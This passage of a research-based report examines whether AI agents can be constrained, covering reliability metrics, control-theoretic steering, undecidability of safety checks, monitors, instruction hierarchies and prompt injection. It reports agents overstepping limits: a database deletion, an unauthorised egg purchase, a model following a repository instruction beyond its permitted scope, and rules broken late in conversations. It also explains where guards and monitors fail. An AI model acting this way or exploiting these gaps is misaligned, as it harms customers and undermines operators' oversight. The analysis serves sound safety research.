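| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| Five successes in five attempts | 33% | 80% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 99.97% | 80% |

Agent A is better for a programmer who can run it five times and keep the attempt that passes the tests, but agent B is better for an airline, whose customers get only one attempt. Once the airline knows that agent B fails on, say, bookings with infants, it can send those bookings to a person and use the agent for the rest. It cannot do this with agent A, which might fail on any task.

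A consistent agent is not necessarily under control, since one that cancelled the connecting flight every time would also score 1. Consistent failure is easier to prevent because a test can find it and software can then block it, whereas an inconsistent agent may behave well throughout the test.

### Fifteen models, measured twelve ways

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks:

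- GAIA contains questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They used 165 of its tasks. People typically answer more than 90% correctly.
- τ-bench simulates customers who want to change bookings, get refunds or cancel. The agent has a policy to follow and tools that alter a database, and it passes if the database ends in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

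Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They combined the results into twelve measures.

| Dimension | Measure | What it records |
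|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts give the same result |
| | Action types | Whether the agent uses the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether time and cost stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when someone rewords the request |
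| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

Some of the results are encouraging. Calibration has improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. The newest leading models break rules much less often on τ-bench, and most of their violations are of low or moderate severity. Nearly all the models handle failed tools and changed formats well, although the researchers tested only a limited range of disruptions.

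Other measures have improved little. Outcome consistency remains low across all the models, so agents that can solve a task often fail to solve it again. They tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models are frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways. Many models are also sensitive to rewording, even though they handle a broken connection without trouble. This is a serious weakness in customer service, where nobody can control how customers write.

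Over about two years, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited choice of actions makes consistent behaviour easier, but they acknowledge that the benchmarks differ in other ways.

Better calibration is of limited use unless discrimination also improves. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the airline decide which cases to send to a person. On GAIA, discrimination has not noticeably improved, and it has fallen in some of the newest models. On τ-bench it has generally improved, but for most models, discarding the answers with the lowest confidence worked no better than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline that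 relied on most of these agents to ask for help when unsure would miss many of their failures.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and no deliberate attacks. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether agents had broken rules and how seriously, and its judgments may be wrong. Another team could also reasonably choose measures other than the study's twelve, or combine them differently. The researchers note, for example, that consistency is undesirable in a tool for generating ideas.

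Two features of the method probably make the agents look more consistent than they are. Where possible, the researchers set the models to choose the most probable next word every time, which removes a major source of variation that many products retain. Five attempts are also too few to measure consistency without bias. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a true score of 0.36, but the formula gives it an average of 0.49 from five attempts, because a small number of results can match by chance. Both features therefore strengthen the finding that consistency is low.

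The safety results are weaker evidence. An agent makes only 130 runs on τ-bench under standard conditions. Even if it broke no rules in any of them, and repeated attempts at the same task counted as independent, its true violation rate could be as high as 2.3%. The decline in violations may well be real, but 130 runs are too few to show that any agent's violation rate is low enough for a busy airline.

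Rabanser and colleagues also argue that measures like theirs could have given early warning of Replit's deletion of a database, Operator's purchase of eggs and the New York chatbot's illegal advice. This is plausible for the chatbot, since it would have been easy to ask it the same legal question several times. But they matched the measures to the incidents afterwards and did not test those systems, so their argument does not show how many false alarms the measures would have raised.

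### Rare failures that cost the most

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately. They reason that violations are a tail phenomenon, meaning that the rare extremes matter most, and an average would hide them. Their safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

with severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. Suppose an agent scores 0.7 for consistency, 0.8 for predictability, 0.9 for robustness and a perfect 1 for safety. The average of the four is 0.85. If the agent now causes harm of the highest severity in 1% of its tasks, its safety score falls to 0.99 and the average to 0.8475. Few buyers would notice the change.

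Keeping safety separate solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is also an average. An agent that causes minor harm in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as the one that causes the worst harm in 1%. The scores match because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, but deleting a company's live database does far more than four times as much harm as misfiling a document.

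Losses are heavy-tailed when a few events account for a large share of the total. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 violations cost an airline $100 each and the remaining one costs $1 million. The average cost is about $1,100, and the expensive case accounts for 91% of the total. An airline that studied 100 violations would have a 90% chance of missing that case and estimating the average at $100. Nobody has established how heavy the tail is for AI agents, but the incidents described earlier range from an overpriced box of eggs to an intrusion into a company's production servers.

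Safety engineers deal with this by setting separate limits for the worst failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. According to the equipment makers PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs, a safety function needed only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown valve, meets SIL 4 if it fails between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed. The probability of dangerous failure must therefore be below 10⁻⁴. Rabanser and colleagues give the limit as 10⁻⁵, which is the lower end of the range.

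The correction reduces the number of clean trials needed from about 300,000 to about 30,000. However, this range is for functions needed no more than about once a year, and a busy agent works all day. For functions in frequent or continuous use, SIL 4 requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 million clean hours, or about 3.4 years with 10,000 copies running. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. An agent controlling industrial equipment might need SIL 4, though a refund agent needs far less.

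### When an average is enough

An average is a sound basis for a decision when errors are small, reversible and reviewed before they take effect. Suppose the airline's agent only drafts replies, and a clerk reads each draft before sending or discarding it. Reading takes one minute, and a usable draft saves five. If 80% of the drafts are usable, the agent saves an average of 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3 minutes per message. The airline doesn't need a guarantee about any single draft, so it should compare models by their average quality.

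Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone. They suggest that human review explains why programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

All three conditions have to hold at once. If the clerk overlooks one bad draft in ten, 2% of all messages will go out with errors, which is tolerable if the error is a clumsy sentence but not if it is a promise of a refund. A clerk who has read 500 good drafts in a row may also stop reading carefully, so a higher average can make the review weaker. And even a careful clerk who reads drafts one at a time will miss a biased pattern of refunds.

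## What control theory says about steering language models

Control theory studies which outputs any permitted input could produce, and from which starting points, rather than averaging over a set of tests. Since 2023, several research groups have applied it to language models, mostly to find out how far a prompt can steer them. Limiting a model requires preventing certain outputs, but this research has shown more about getting a model to produce an output than about preventing one.

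### States, inputs and reachable sets

Suppose the airline wants to control how formally its agent writes, and has software that scores each message from 0 (very casual) to 1 (very formal). Control theory describes this with a few terms:

- The state is the conversation so far, which the model reads before replying.
- The control input is whatever the person steering the model can change, such as the instruction "Write a reply with a formality of 0.7".
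- The measured output is the score of the reply. The rule that turns a reply into a score is the readout.
- The reachable set of a starting state contains every score that some permitted input can produce from it within a fixed number of turns.
- The controllable set contains the scores that are reachable from every starting state.

If the customer opens politely, the airline's instructions might be able to produce any score from 0.2 to 1. If the customer opens with a legal threat, they might produce only scores from 0.6 to 1. If these are the only two openings, the controllable set is 0.6 to 1, because the airline can get a more casual reply, scoring below 0.6, only after the polite opening.

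The control input can be a prompt or an edit to the model's parameters or activations, such as the edit that reduced bias in hiring decisions. *When control meets large language models* covers both kinds. Most of the research below concerns prompts, because prompts are what users and most operators can change.

### The first analyses

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, gave what they believe was the first formal definition of controllability for language models. They define a meaning as a group of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with some small probability, so they call a model controllable only if a user can steer it to any meaning almost certainly. They conclude that chatbots meet this standard.

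The proof relies on an untested assumption that, for practically every meaning the model could express, there is a prompt that leads to it. Soatto and colleagues call this "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say that testing it would take experiments too large to carry out.

If they are right, a malicious customer can steer the airline's agent as well as the airline can. Soatto and colleagues suggest safeguards that resemble obstacle avoidance in robotics. The designer would add a second control input that steers the model away before it reaches a forbidden region, chosen to maximise the number of turns an adversary needs while changing harmless conversations as little as possible. The researchers do not expect a computationally practical solution for current models without further assumptions. Requiring more turns also does not make an attack impossible.

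Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured reachability directly. They worked with tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Given a collection of passages, each paired with a target token, a model is k-ε controllable if

probability that no prompt of at most k tokens produces the target ≤ ε

They used search algorithms to find prompts that, placed before a short Wikipedia passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. They tested prompts of up to 10 tokens on three older models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

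| Target token | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|
| The word or piece that really came next | over 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | at least 85% |
| A token drawn evenly from the most to the least likely (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely. These experiments controlled only a single token of output, so they do not show that a short prompt could dictate a whole message or a series of tool calls. The figures are also lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work. An output's low probability under ordinary prompts is weak evidence that no prompt can produce it, and Bhargava and colleagues write that such measures "cannot guarantee exclusion from the reachable set".

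They also proved a limit on how prompts can steer a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. The existing text pushes the layer's output in some direction, and part of that push may lead away from the target. If that part is larger than k times a quantity calculated from the layer's weights and the text, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it and reach the target. However, the proof covers only one layer, and a model contains many, along with other components. The threshold also rises with k, so a longer prompt leaves fewer outputs provably out of reach.

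### Estimating what a model can reach

A more recent method treats the model as a black box and needs no assumptions about how it works inside. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate reachable and controllable sets by sampling:

1. Choose a readout, a distribution of starting contexts and a distribution of inputs. In the formality experiments, another model wrote the conversation openings, and the inputs requested formality scores drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
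2. Draw one starting context and run m conversations from it, each with a newly sampled input.
3. Collect the measured outputs. These form the estimated reachable set for that context. For a continuous score such as formality, any value close enough to an observed one also counts as reached.
4. Repeat this for many starting contexts.
5. Keep only the outputs that were reached from every sampled context. This intersection is the estimated controllable set.

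The number of conversations, m, depends on how rare an outcome the tester is willing to miss. As in the rule of three, m independent conversations all miss an outcome of probability p or more with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. If there are N possible outcomes, the chance of missing at least one of those this common is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping that chance at or below δ, and running at least as many conversations as there are outcomes, gives

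m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) ÷ log(1 − p))

For a limit, an airline could use just two outcomes, violating and not violating, so N = 2. With δ = 0.05, the bound gives:

| Rarest outcome covered, p | Conversations needed per starting context |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 368 |
| 0.001 | 3,688 |
| 0.00001 | about 369,000 |

These numbers are slightly higher than the rule of three gives, because the bound allows for missing either outcome. (One worked example in *GenCtrl* calls for 2,204 samples to test eight levels of toxicity with p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, but the formula gives about 5,070.)

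Cheng and colleagues treat any outcome rarer than p as negligible and leave it out of the set they are estimating. This is reasonable for testing whether the airline can obtain formal replies, since a style that appears once in 200 attempts is of little use, but it is less reasonable for testing whether an agent breaks rules. With p = 0.01, an agent that promised a forbidden refund in one conversation in 200 could pass. The published experiments used a looser threshold, p = 0.05.

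The guarantee also holds only for the distributions and readout chosen at the start. If the airline samples only polite requests in English, the guarantee does not cover angry customers, other languages or documents pasted into the conversation. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to new choices of distribution or readout, and they leave it to the user to choose well.

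### Small models, simple requests

Cheng and colleagues tested three models with three or four billion parameters (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B). They asked each model for a very short story with a given level of formality. If the story missed the target, they told the model whether it was too formal or too casual, and gave the requested and actual scores. Each conversation could last up to five turns. They called a model fully controllable if every level of formality was reachable from at least 90% of openings.

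None of the three models was fully controllable when the request contained no examples. When it contained five examples of stories at different levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

Feedback often made the models overshoot. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B was asked to write a story with a formality of 96.31%. Its first attempt scored 99.72%. It then wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. Told each time that the sentence was too formal, it tried two variations that replaced "at once" with a synonym, then returned to exactly the same sentence.

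A fully controllable model may still not do what it is asked. Controllability requires only that some input produces each score, so a model that wrote casually when asked for formality, and formally when asked for casualness, could qualify. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between the requested and actual scores. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and no examples, the average gap was about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for scores chosen at random. Random scores are a weak baseline, because a model that always scored exactly 0.5 would also miss by 0.25 on average. The Qwen model's scores tended to rise with the requested ones, so it followed the request, but loosely.

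The gap between what a model can produce and what it produces on request was widest in a test of image generators. Two of them could produce every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced barely correlated with the level requested.

Average accuracy was also a poor guide to controllability. SmolLM3-3B usually complied when asked for an even or an odd number, but it was not controllable on this task because its results depended on how the conversation had opened. Success on one simple task did little to predict success on another. Qwen3-4B succeeded completely on the even-or-odd task, but when it was asked for a sentence with a given average word length, the controllable set covered only 7% of the range. It sometimes fell back on stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog".

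Controllability rose with size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the gap between requested and actual formality shrank little beyond about 4 billion. Models larger than these may well follow such requests far better, but the study did not test frontier models or agents with tools. It shows that controllability can fail on easy tasks, but does not estimate how often it fails in deployed systems.

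### Obtaining an output and excluding one

Steering and limiting a model involve different claims:

- Steering: for every starting context, some input produces the wanted output.
- Limiting: for every starting context, no permitted input produces a forbidden output.

The airline can establish the steering claim for one context by finding a single prompt that works. No list of successful tests can prove the limiting claim, which is the strictest claim of control described earlier. Most of the evidence so far concerns steering. For example, Bhargava and colleagues' searches can show that an output is reachable but never that it is unreachable.

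The last step of the GenCtrl method also suits steering better than testing a limit. Suppose the airline samples 60 openings and finds that, from six of them, some input gets the agent to reveal another customer's booking. Because this output is not reachable from the other 54, intersecting the 60 reachable sets leaves it out of the controllable set, even though customers can obtain it. To test a limit, the airline should instead take the union of the reachable sets, which includes every output that appears in any of them. It can use the same samples, but they still cover only outcomes of probability p or more under the inputs the airline chose.

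Making an agent easier to steer can even weaken a limit on its behavior, since a customer may also find it easier to misdirect. The finding that larger models are more controllable therefore suggests that it is easier to write instructions for them, but not necessarily to enforce those instructions.

### What no general checker can decide

Sampling can never cover every input. A better method would be for software to examine an agent's code and weights and prove that no input leads to a violation. This may be possible for particular agents, but no procedure can do it for all of them.

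The reason is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others do not, the property is called non-trivial, and no procedure can decide for every program whether the program has it.

The usual proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out, starts from Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. The same reasoning applies to an airline's refund limit:

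1. Suppose a checker could examine any program and correctly report whether it would ever issue a refund above $200.
2. Take any program P, and write a new program that first runs P with no access to the refund system, then issues a $500 refund.
3. The new program breaks the limit if P eventually stops. If P runs forever, the refund never happens.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

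*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this to the agent loop. In its construction, an agent asks a computer to run a harmless program and, once it receives a result, asks for a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will become dangerous then requires knowing whether the harmless program stops. The difficulty comes from the tool, because even a model that always produces its next request in a fixed amount of time can request a program whose running time nobody can predict.

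They also prove that every method of predicting whether agents are safe is wrong about at least one agent. This agent applies the method to its own description, then runs a harmless program if the method predicts danger and a dangerous one if it predicts safety. Nobody would deploy such an agent to handle refunds, but its existence refutes any claim that a method works for every agent.

Real computers have finite memory, and an airline can stop its agent after 50 steps. The theorem then no longer applies, because software could in principle work through every case. However, Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is PSPACE-complete when context and running time are bounded. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves all large cases in a practical amount of time.

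### Building systems that people can check

These results concern arbitrary agents, but an airline needs to check only its own and can choose a design that is easier to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but point out that developers can build systems from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned. They recommend building alignment into the architecture instead of adding it to a finished model, and requiring that the system always stops after a finite number of steps.

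This answers the theorem but leaves most of the engineering to do. No one has proven that the operations that make up today's language models are aligned. A proof would also have to cover the combination of those operations, since agents that are safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group, as Franco and Gershenson note.

Some traits that matter may also fall outside Rice's theorem. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues' argument from computability theory that nobody could decide whether an arbitrary machine would harm people. Fox finds that Rice's theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether a machine has a given trait, such as being contained or moral. This finding does not provide a method of checking for such traits.

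Software can still get many individual cases of an undecidable problem right. For example, specialised tools analyse whether particular programs stop. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) found that leading reasoning models came close to these tools in predicting the answer, but were much worse at producing a valid proof. An airline could use such predictions to find programs that may never stop, but a correct prediction without a proof is not a guarantee.

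Another option is to check one plan at a time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a plan as a finite list of actions that software can check against a formally stated safety property. For a rebooking, the property might be that no action cancels a flight the customer did not name. Checking a short list for this is easy, but translating everything the customer wants into formal properties is harder, and an agent that plans as it goes has no complete list to check.

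In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out which limits software can enforce perfectly by inspecting outputs. They consider a model that can produce any finite text, and a guard that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. Such a guard exists if and only if some procedure can decide which outputs are forbidden. A ban on a fixed list of phrases meets this condition. A rule to say only what is true does not, even for statements of arithmetic alone, and neither does a general ban on code that would do something harmful when run.

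If no procedure can decide, for every possible output, whether it follows a policy, then any guard for that policy will misjudge infinitely many possible outputs. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Amer and colleagues stress that the result sets no minimum for the average error rate, because nearly all of the misjudged texts might be ones that the model almost never writes. A guard could therefore make very few mistakes in practice, but the theorem can't be used to determine whether a particular airline's guard would.

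A perfect check may also be possible later, when the agent acts. Nobody can write software that reads any script an agent produces and always determines whether it will request a refund above $200, but the $200 cap is easy to enforce on each request as it arrives. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor, software that watches actions as they happen, can exactly enforce a limit if it observes every action, can stop each one, and has a procedure for deciding which sequences of actions are forbidden. The monitor would enforce only the rules that someone wrote down, but those rules can apply to sequences, so it could also add up the three $200 refunds for one complaint and block the second.

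## Constraints the model is asked to follow

A monitor can cap the refunds an airline's agent issues because someone can write the cap as a procedure. Nobody knows how to write "treat customers fairly" as a procedure, so the airline has to rely on the model to follow that rule. The model's developer can train it to follow the rule, the airline can include the rule in its instructions, and someone with access to the model's internals can adjust them while it runs. These methods change how likely each output is, but they do not make any output impossible.

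At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are z₁ to z_V, then

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_V))

Training, instructions and internal adjustments all change the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Softmax turns each score z into a probability proportional to e^z, which is above zero for any finite z, so every token, and therefore every sequence of tokens, keeps some probability. Many products discard the least likely tokens at each step, but which tokens they discard depends on the conversation, so a sentence that is impossible in one conversation may be possible in another.

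### Training on preferences and principles

In preference training, people write examples of good answers for a model to imitate, then rate answers that the model writes itself. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rated answers more likely. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an early success of this method, in which people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

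Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With a common form of this penalty, the best the training can do is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model promises a forbidden refund in 20% of its answers to some question, and these answers earn 4β less reward than the others. After ideal training, the share falls to about 0.5%. If the gap is 8β, it falls to about 0.008%. Real training only approximates this, and it works only if the ratings mark the promise as bad.

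The ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour. Developers often use a model as the judge because human raters are slow and expensive. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested such judges on cases where a user's request conflicted with the operator's instructions. The judges tended to rate the answer that obeyed the user higher, and on one set of these conflicts most did significantly worse than random guessing. Training a model on these ratings would teach it to disobey the operator in such conflicts.

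Developers can also train a model on written principles, as Anthropic did with constitutional AI in 2022. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of the principles, and is then trained on the rewritten answers. A model also judges which of two answers better follows the principles, and these judgements replace human ratings. Written principles make the developer's aims easier to inspect, since anyone can read the principles and object to them. But they affect the model only through training, so writing down a principle does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

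### Adjusting internal representations

Representation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, as in the edit that reduced bias in hiring decisions. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose using it to control how independently an agent behaves. For an agent's persistence in pursuing a goal, their method would work as follows:

1. Record the model's activations in scenarios that involve persistence, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the trait from them.
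2. Train another probe to find a direction, v, along which changing the activations changes the behaviour.
3. While the agent works, replace its activations h with h + αv.
4. Let a controller adjust α until the reading from the first probe reaches the chosen target.

Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". An airline could turn persistence down so that its agent gives up sooner when a fare rule blocks a change. The agent might then also give up when a booking lookup briefly fails, unless the model represents these two kinds of persistence separately. Boddy and Joseph say the proposal still needs empirical validation. An experiment would have to show that the agent's behaviour changes with the probe's reading.

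The hiring edit is better tested, but it did not fully close the gaps and seems to have had side effects. Li and colleagues object that this kind of steering affects what a model is likely to do but does not determine what the deployed system must do when someone intervenes.

### Constrained decoding

Unlike an instruction, constrained decoding removes some of the model's possible outputs. Before each token is chosen, software assigns zero probability to every token that would break a required format.

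Suppose the airline's refund requests must contain a whole number of dollars from 0 to 200. Once the model has written "20", the software only lets it add a "0" or end the number. The model cannot request $201, whatever scores it gives the tokens. The format is guaranteed as long as the software applies it correctly and nothing cuts the output off halfway.

The guarantee covers the format of a request but not the reasons for it. A correctly formatted request for $150 may be based on a delay that never happened, or be for twice what another customer received for the same complaint. A format that requires a booking reference can even cause a falsehood, because an agent without one can complete the request only by inventing it. The designer should therefore also allow "unknown".

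Banning particular words has a similar weakness. The airline could prevent its agent from writing "guaranteed refund", but the agent could still write "you will certainly get your money back".

### An order of authority

An airline that rents a model puts its rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's messages, because it cannot retrain the model whenever the baggage rules change. Developers train models to prioritize these instructions over the user's, and the user's over any in a web page or tool result.

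*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a model to handle user requests that conflict with the system prompt. Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half of a set of requests to create such conflicts, and training rewarded the model for identifying which instruction took priority. The model had to reject the conflicting part of a request while still helping with the rest, and to follow requests that had no conflict.

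In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer measured how well such training works. They tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some conflicts, the user asked the model to break a rule in the system prompt. In others, a tool result contained an instruction that departed from the user's request. The table gives the share of tests in which a model followed the higher-priority instruction.

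| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best models do well on both kinds of conflict, but Grok's results show that a model that resists users may not resist documents. Compliance also depended on the type of rule. On average, models obeyed a ban on one particular tool in 89.5% of tests, but they obeyed a ban on all tools, the closest of these rules to a stop order, in only 53.2%.

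Firmer wording improved compliance. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance with the system prompt from 78.3% to 93.2% on the same set of conflicts. In conflicts involving instructions in tool results, a detailed warning about such instructions raised compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%. An airline can make both changes at almost no cost.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100.0% on 1,824 conflicts with tool results, or about 9,120 runs, but this does not guarantee compliance. Even if it never failed and the runs were independent, by the rule of three, its true violation rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,000. McCauley and colleagues also built the conflicts from fixed templates, whereas an attacker can keep changing the wording until something works.

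### Rules and data in the same text

Well-written conventional software keeps instructions separate from data. If a customer types an instruction into the name field of an airline's booking form, the software stores it as a name. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the airline's rules, the customer's messages and the contents of web pages as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part came from, but they are also tokens, and the model treats them as authoritative only because it was trained to.

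An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in text an agent will read, such as an email or web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) observes that a model can internally give a lower-priority request so much weight that it overrides the system prompt. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites research in which models responded more to social signs of authority, such as claimed expertise, than to formal markers of priority. A customer who writes "I am the duty manager" may therefore have more influence than the airline intended.

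*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recounts a case that OpenAI reported. A model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed an instruction it read in a public code repository to submit a proposed change there.

Training models to ignore every instruction in a document would not solve the problem, because users sometimes want those instructions followed. For example, a customer may forward an email from her travel agent and ask the airline's AI agent to follow the steps in it. *Adversarial Pragmatics* also points out that authority can depend on the action and the time. The travel agent may be entitled to choose her flight but not to cancel the trip, and a marker that identifies only the source of the text does not distinguish an instruction to do one from an instruction to do the other.

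### Many rules at once

*AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. According to Kutomanov, even the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

The more rules a model has to follow, the more likely it is to break at least one, just as a run with more steps is more likely to include a failure. If failures are independent, a model that has to follow all 40 of an airline's rules in 99% of its answers can break each rule no more than about once in 4,000 answers.

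In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured how often models followed every rule they were given while writing a short essay. The rules specified, for example, the number of paragraphs, the first word, and words to include or avoid, and a program checked them all. The study has not been peer reviewed.

| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
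| 10 | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 59% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 12% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 kept all 40 rules in 24% of its answers, partly because a longer list gives it more rules to break. But if it had kept each rule as reliably as it did with 10 rules, it would have kept all 40 in about 77% of its answers, so it must also have broken individual rules more often as the list grew. Fitting more required words into a short essay may have made the task itself harder. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others. None of the rules conflicted with a request, so this comparison does not show which instructions a model would prioritize in a conflict.

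*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 rules. The strongest, GPT-5.5, followed all the rules in less than half of its tests once there were seven, and 12 of the models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Many of the rules were puzzles, such as avoiding a letter throughout an essay, and the models failed about 29% of the tests that contained only one rule. The results are therefore of little use for estimating how many plain rules an airline could expect a model to follow.

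Rules can contradict each other, and 10 rules form 45 pairs that might do so, while 50 rules form 1,225. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that such conflicts help explain why models follow long lists less well. But the models Vasileva tested still failed, even though she had removed combinations that were impossible to satisfy. Their failures on different rules were nearly independent, so rearranging the list would not have helped. Asking the models to plan first made no difference, and allowing them to correct their answers or try five times let them follow only one or two more rules.

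Other results look far better. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* asked models to include up to 500 given words in a business report, and the best model included 68% of them. The software company Arize repeated the test in 2026 in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, and GPT 5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

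This is impressive progress, but a report that includes 99% of 5,000 keywords still omits 50, and it can count as a failure on Eliav's measure. Which measure matters depends on the rules. A missing keyword may do no harm, but an agent that follows 39 of 40 rules and skips the identity check could give a stranger access to a booking.

### Rules that fade during a long run

An agent may follow a rule at first and break it later. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a conversation in which GPT-5.4 received the rule "Never recommend any product priced above $50". Eight turns later, it recommended headphones costing $349.

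*SEQUOR* (2026) tested models on 50-turn conversations. Kutomanov reports that accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last with one rule, and by more than 38% with several. It fell slightly further when the rules arrived one after another. Accuracy recovered sharply when the rules were replaced, which suggests that the age of a rule matters as well as the length of the conversation.

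Agents may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had agents read a list of rules early in a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16, though it always included a required incident number. An operator who checked only for the number would have thought the model was still following the rules.

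Gamage used formatting rules as stand-ins for security rules, and one of the models, Gemma 4 31B, showed almost no decay. Kutomanov also cites a study in which models followed prohibitions almost as well when they had to do a second task at the same time. Compliance with prohibitions may therefore decline mainly over long runs, or only in some models. In the study Kutomanov cites, repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. Scaffolding can repeat the instructions automatically, but the model may still not follow them.

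### ControlBench

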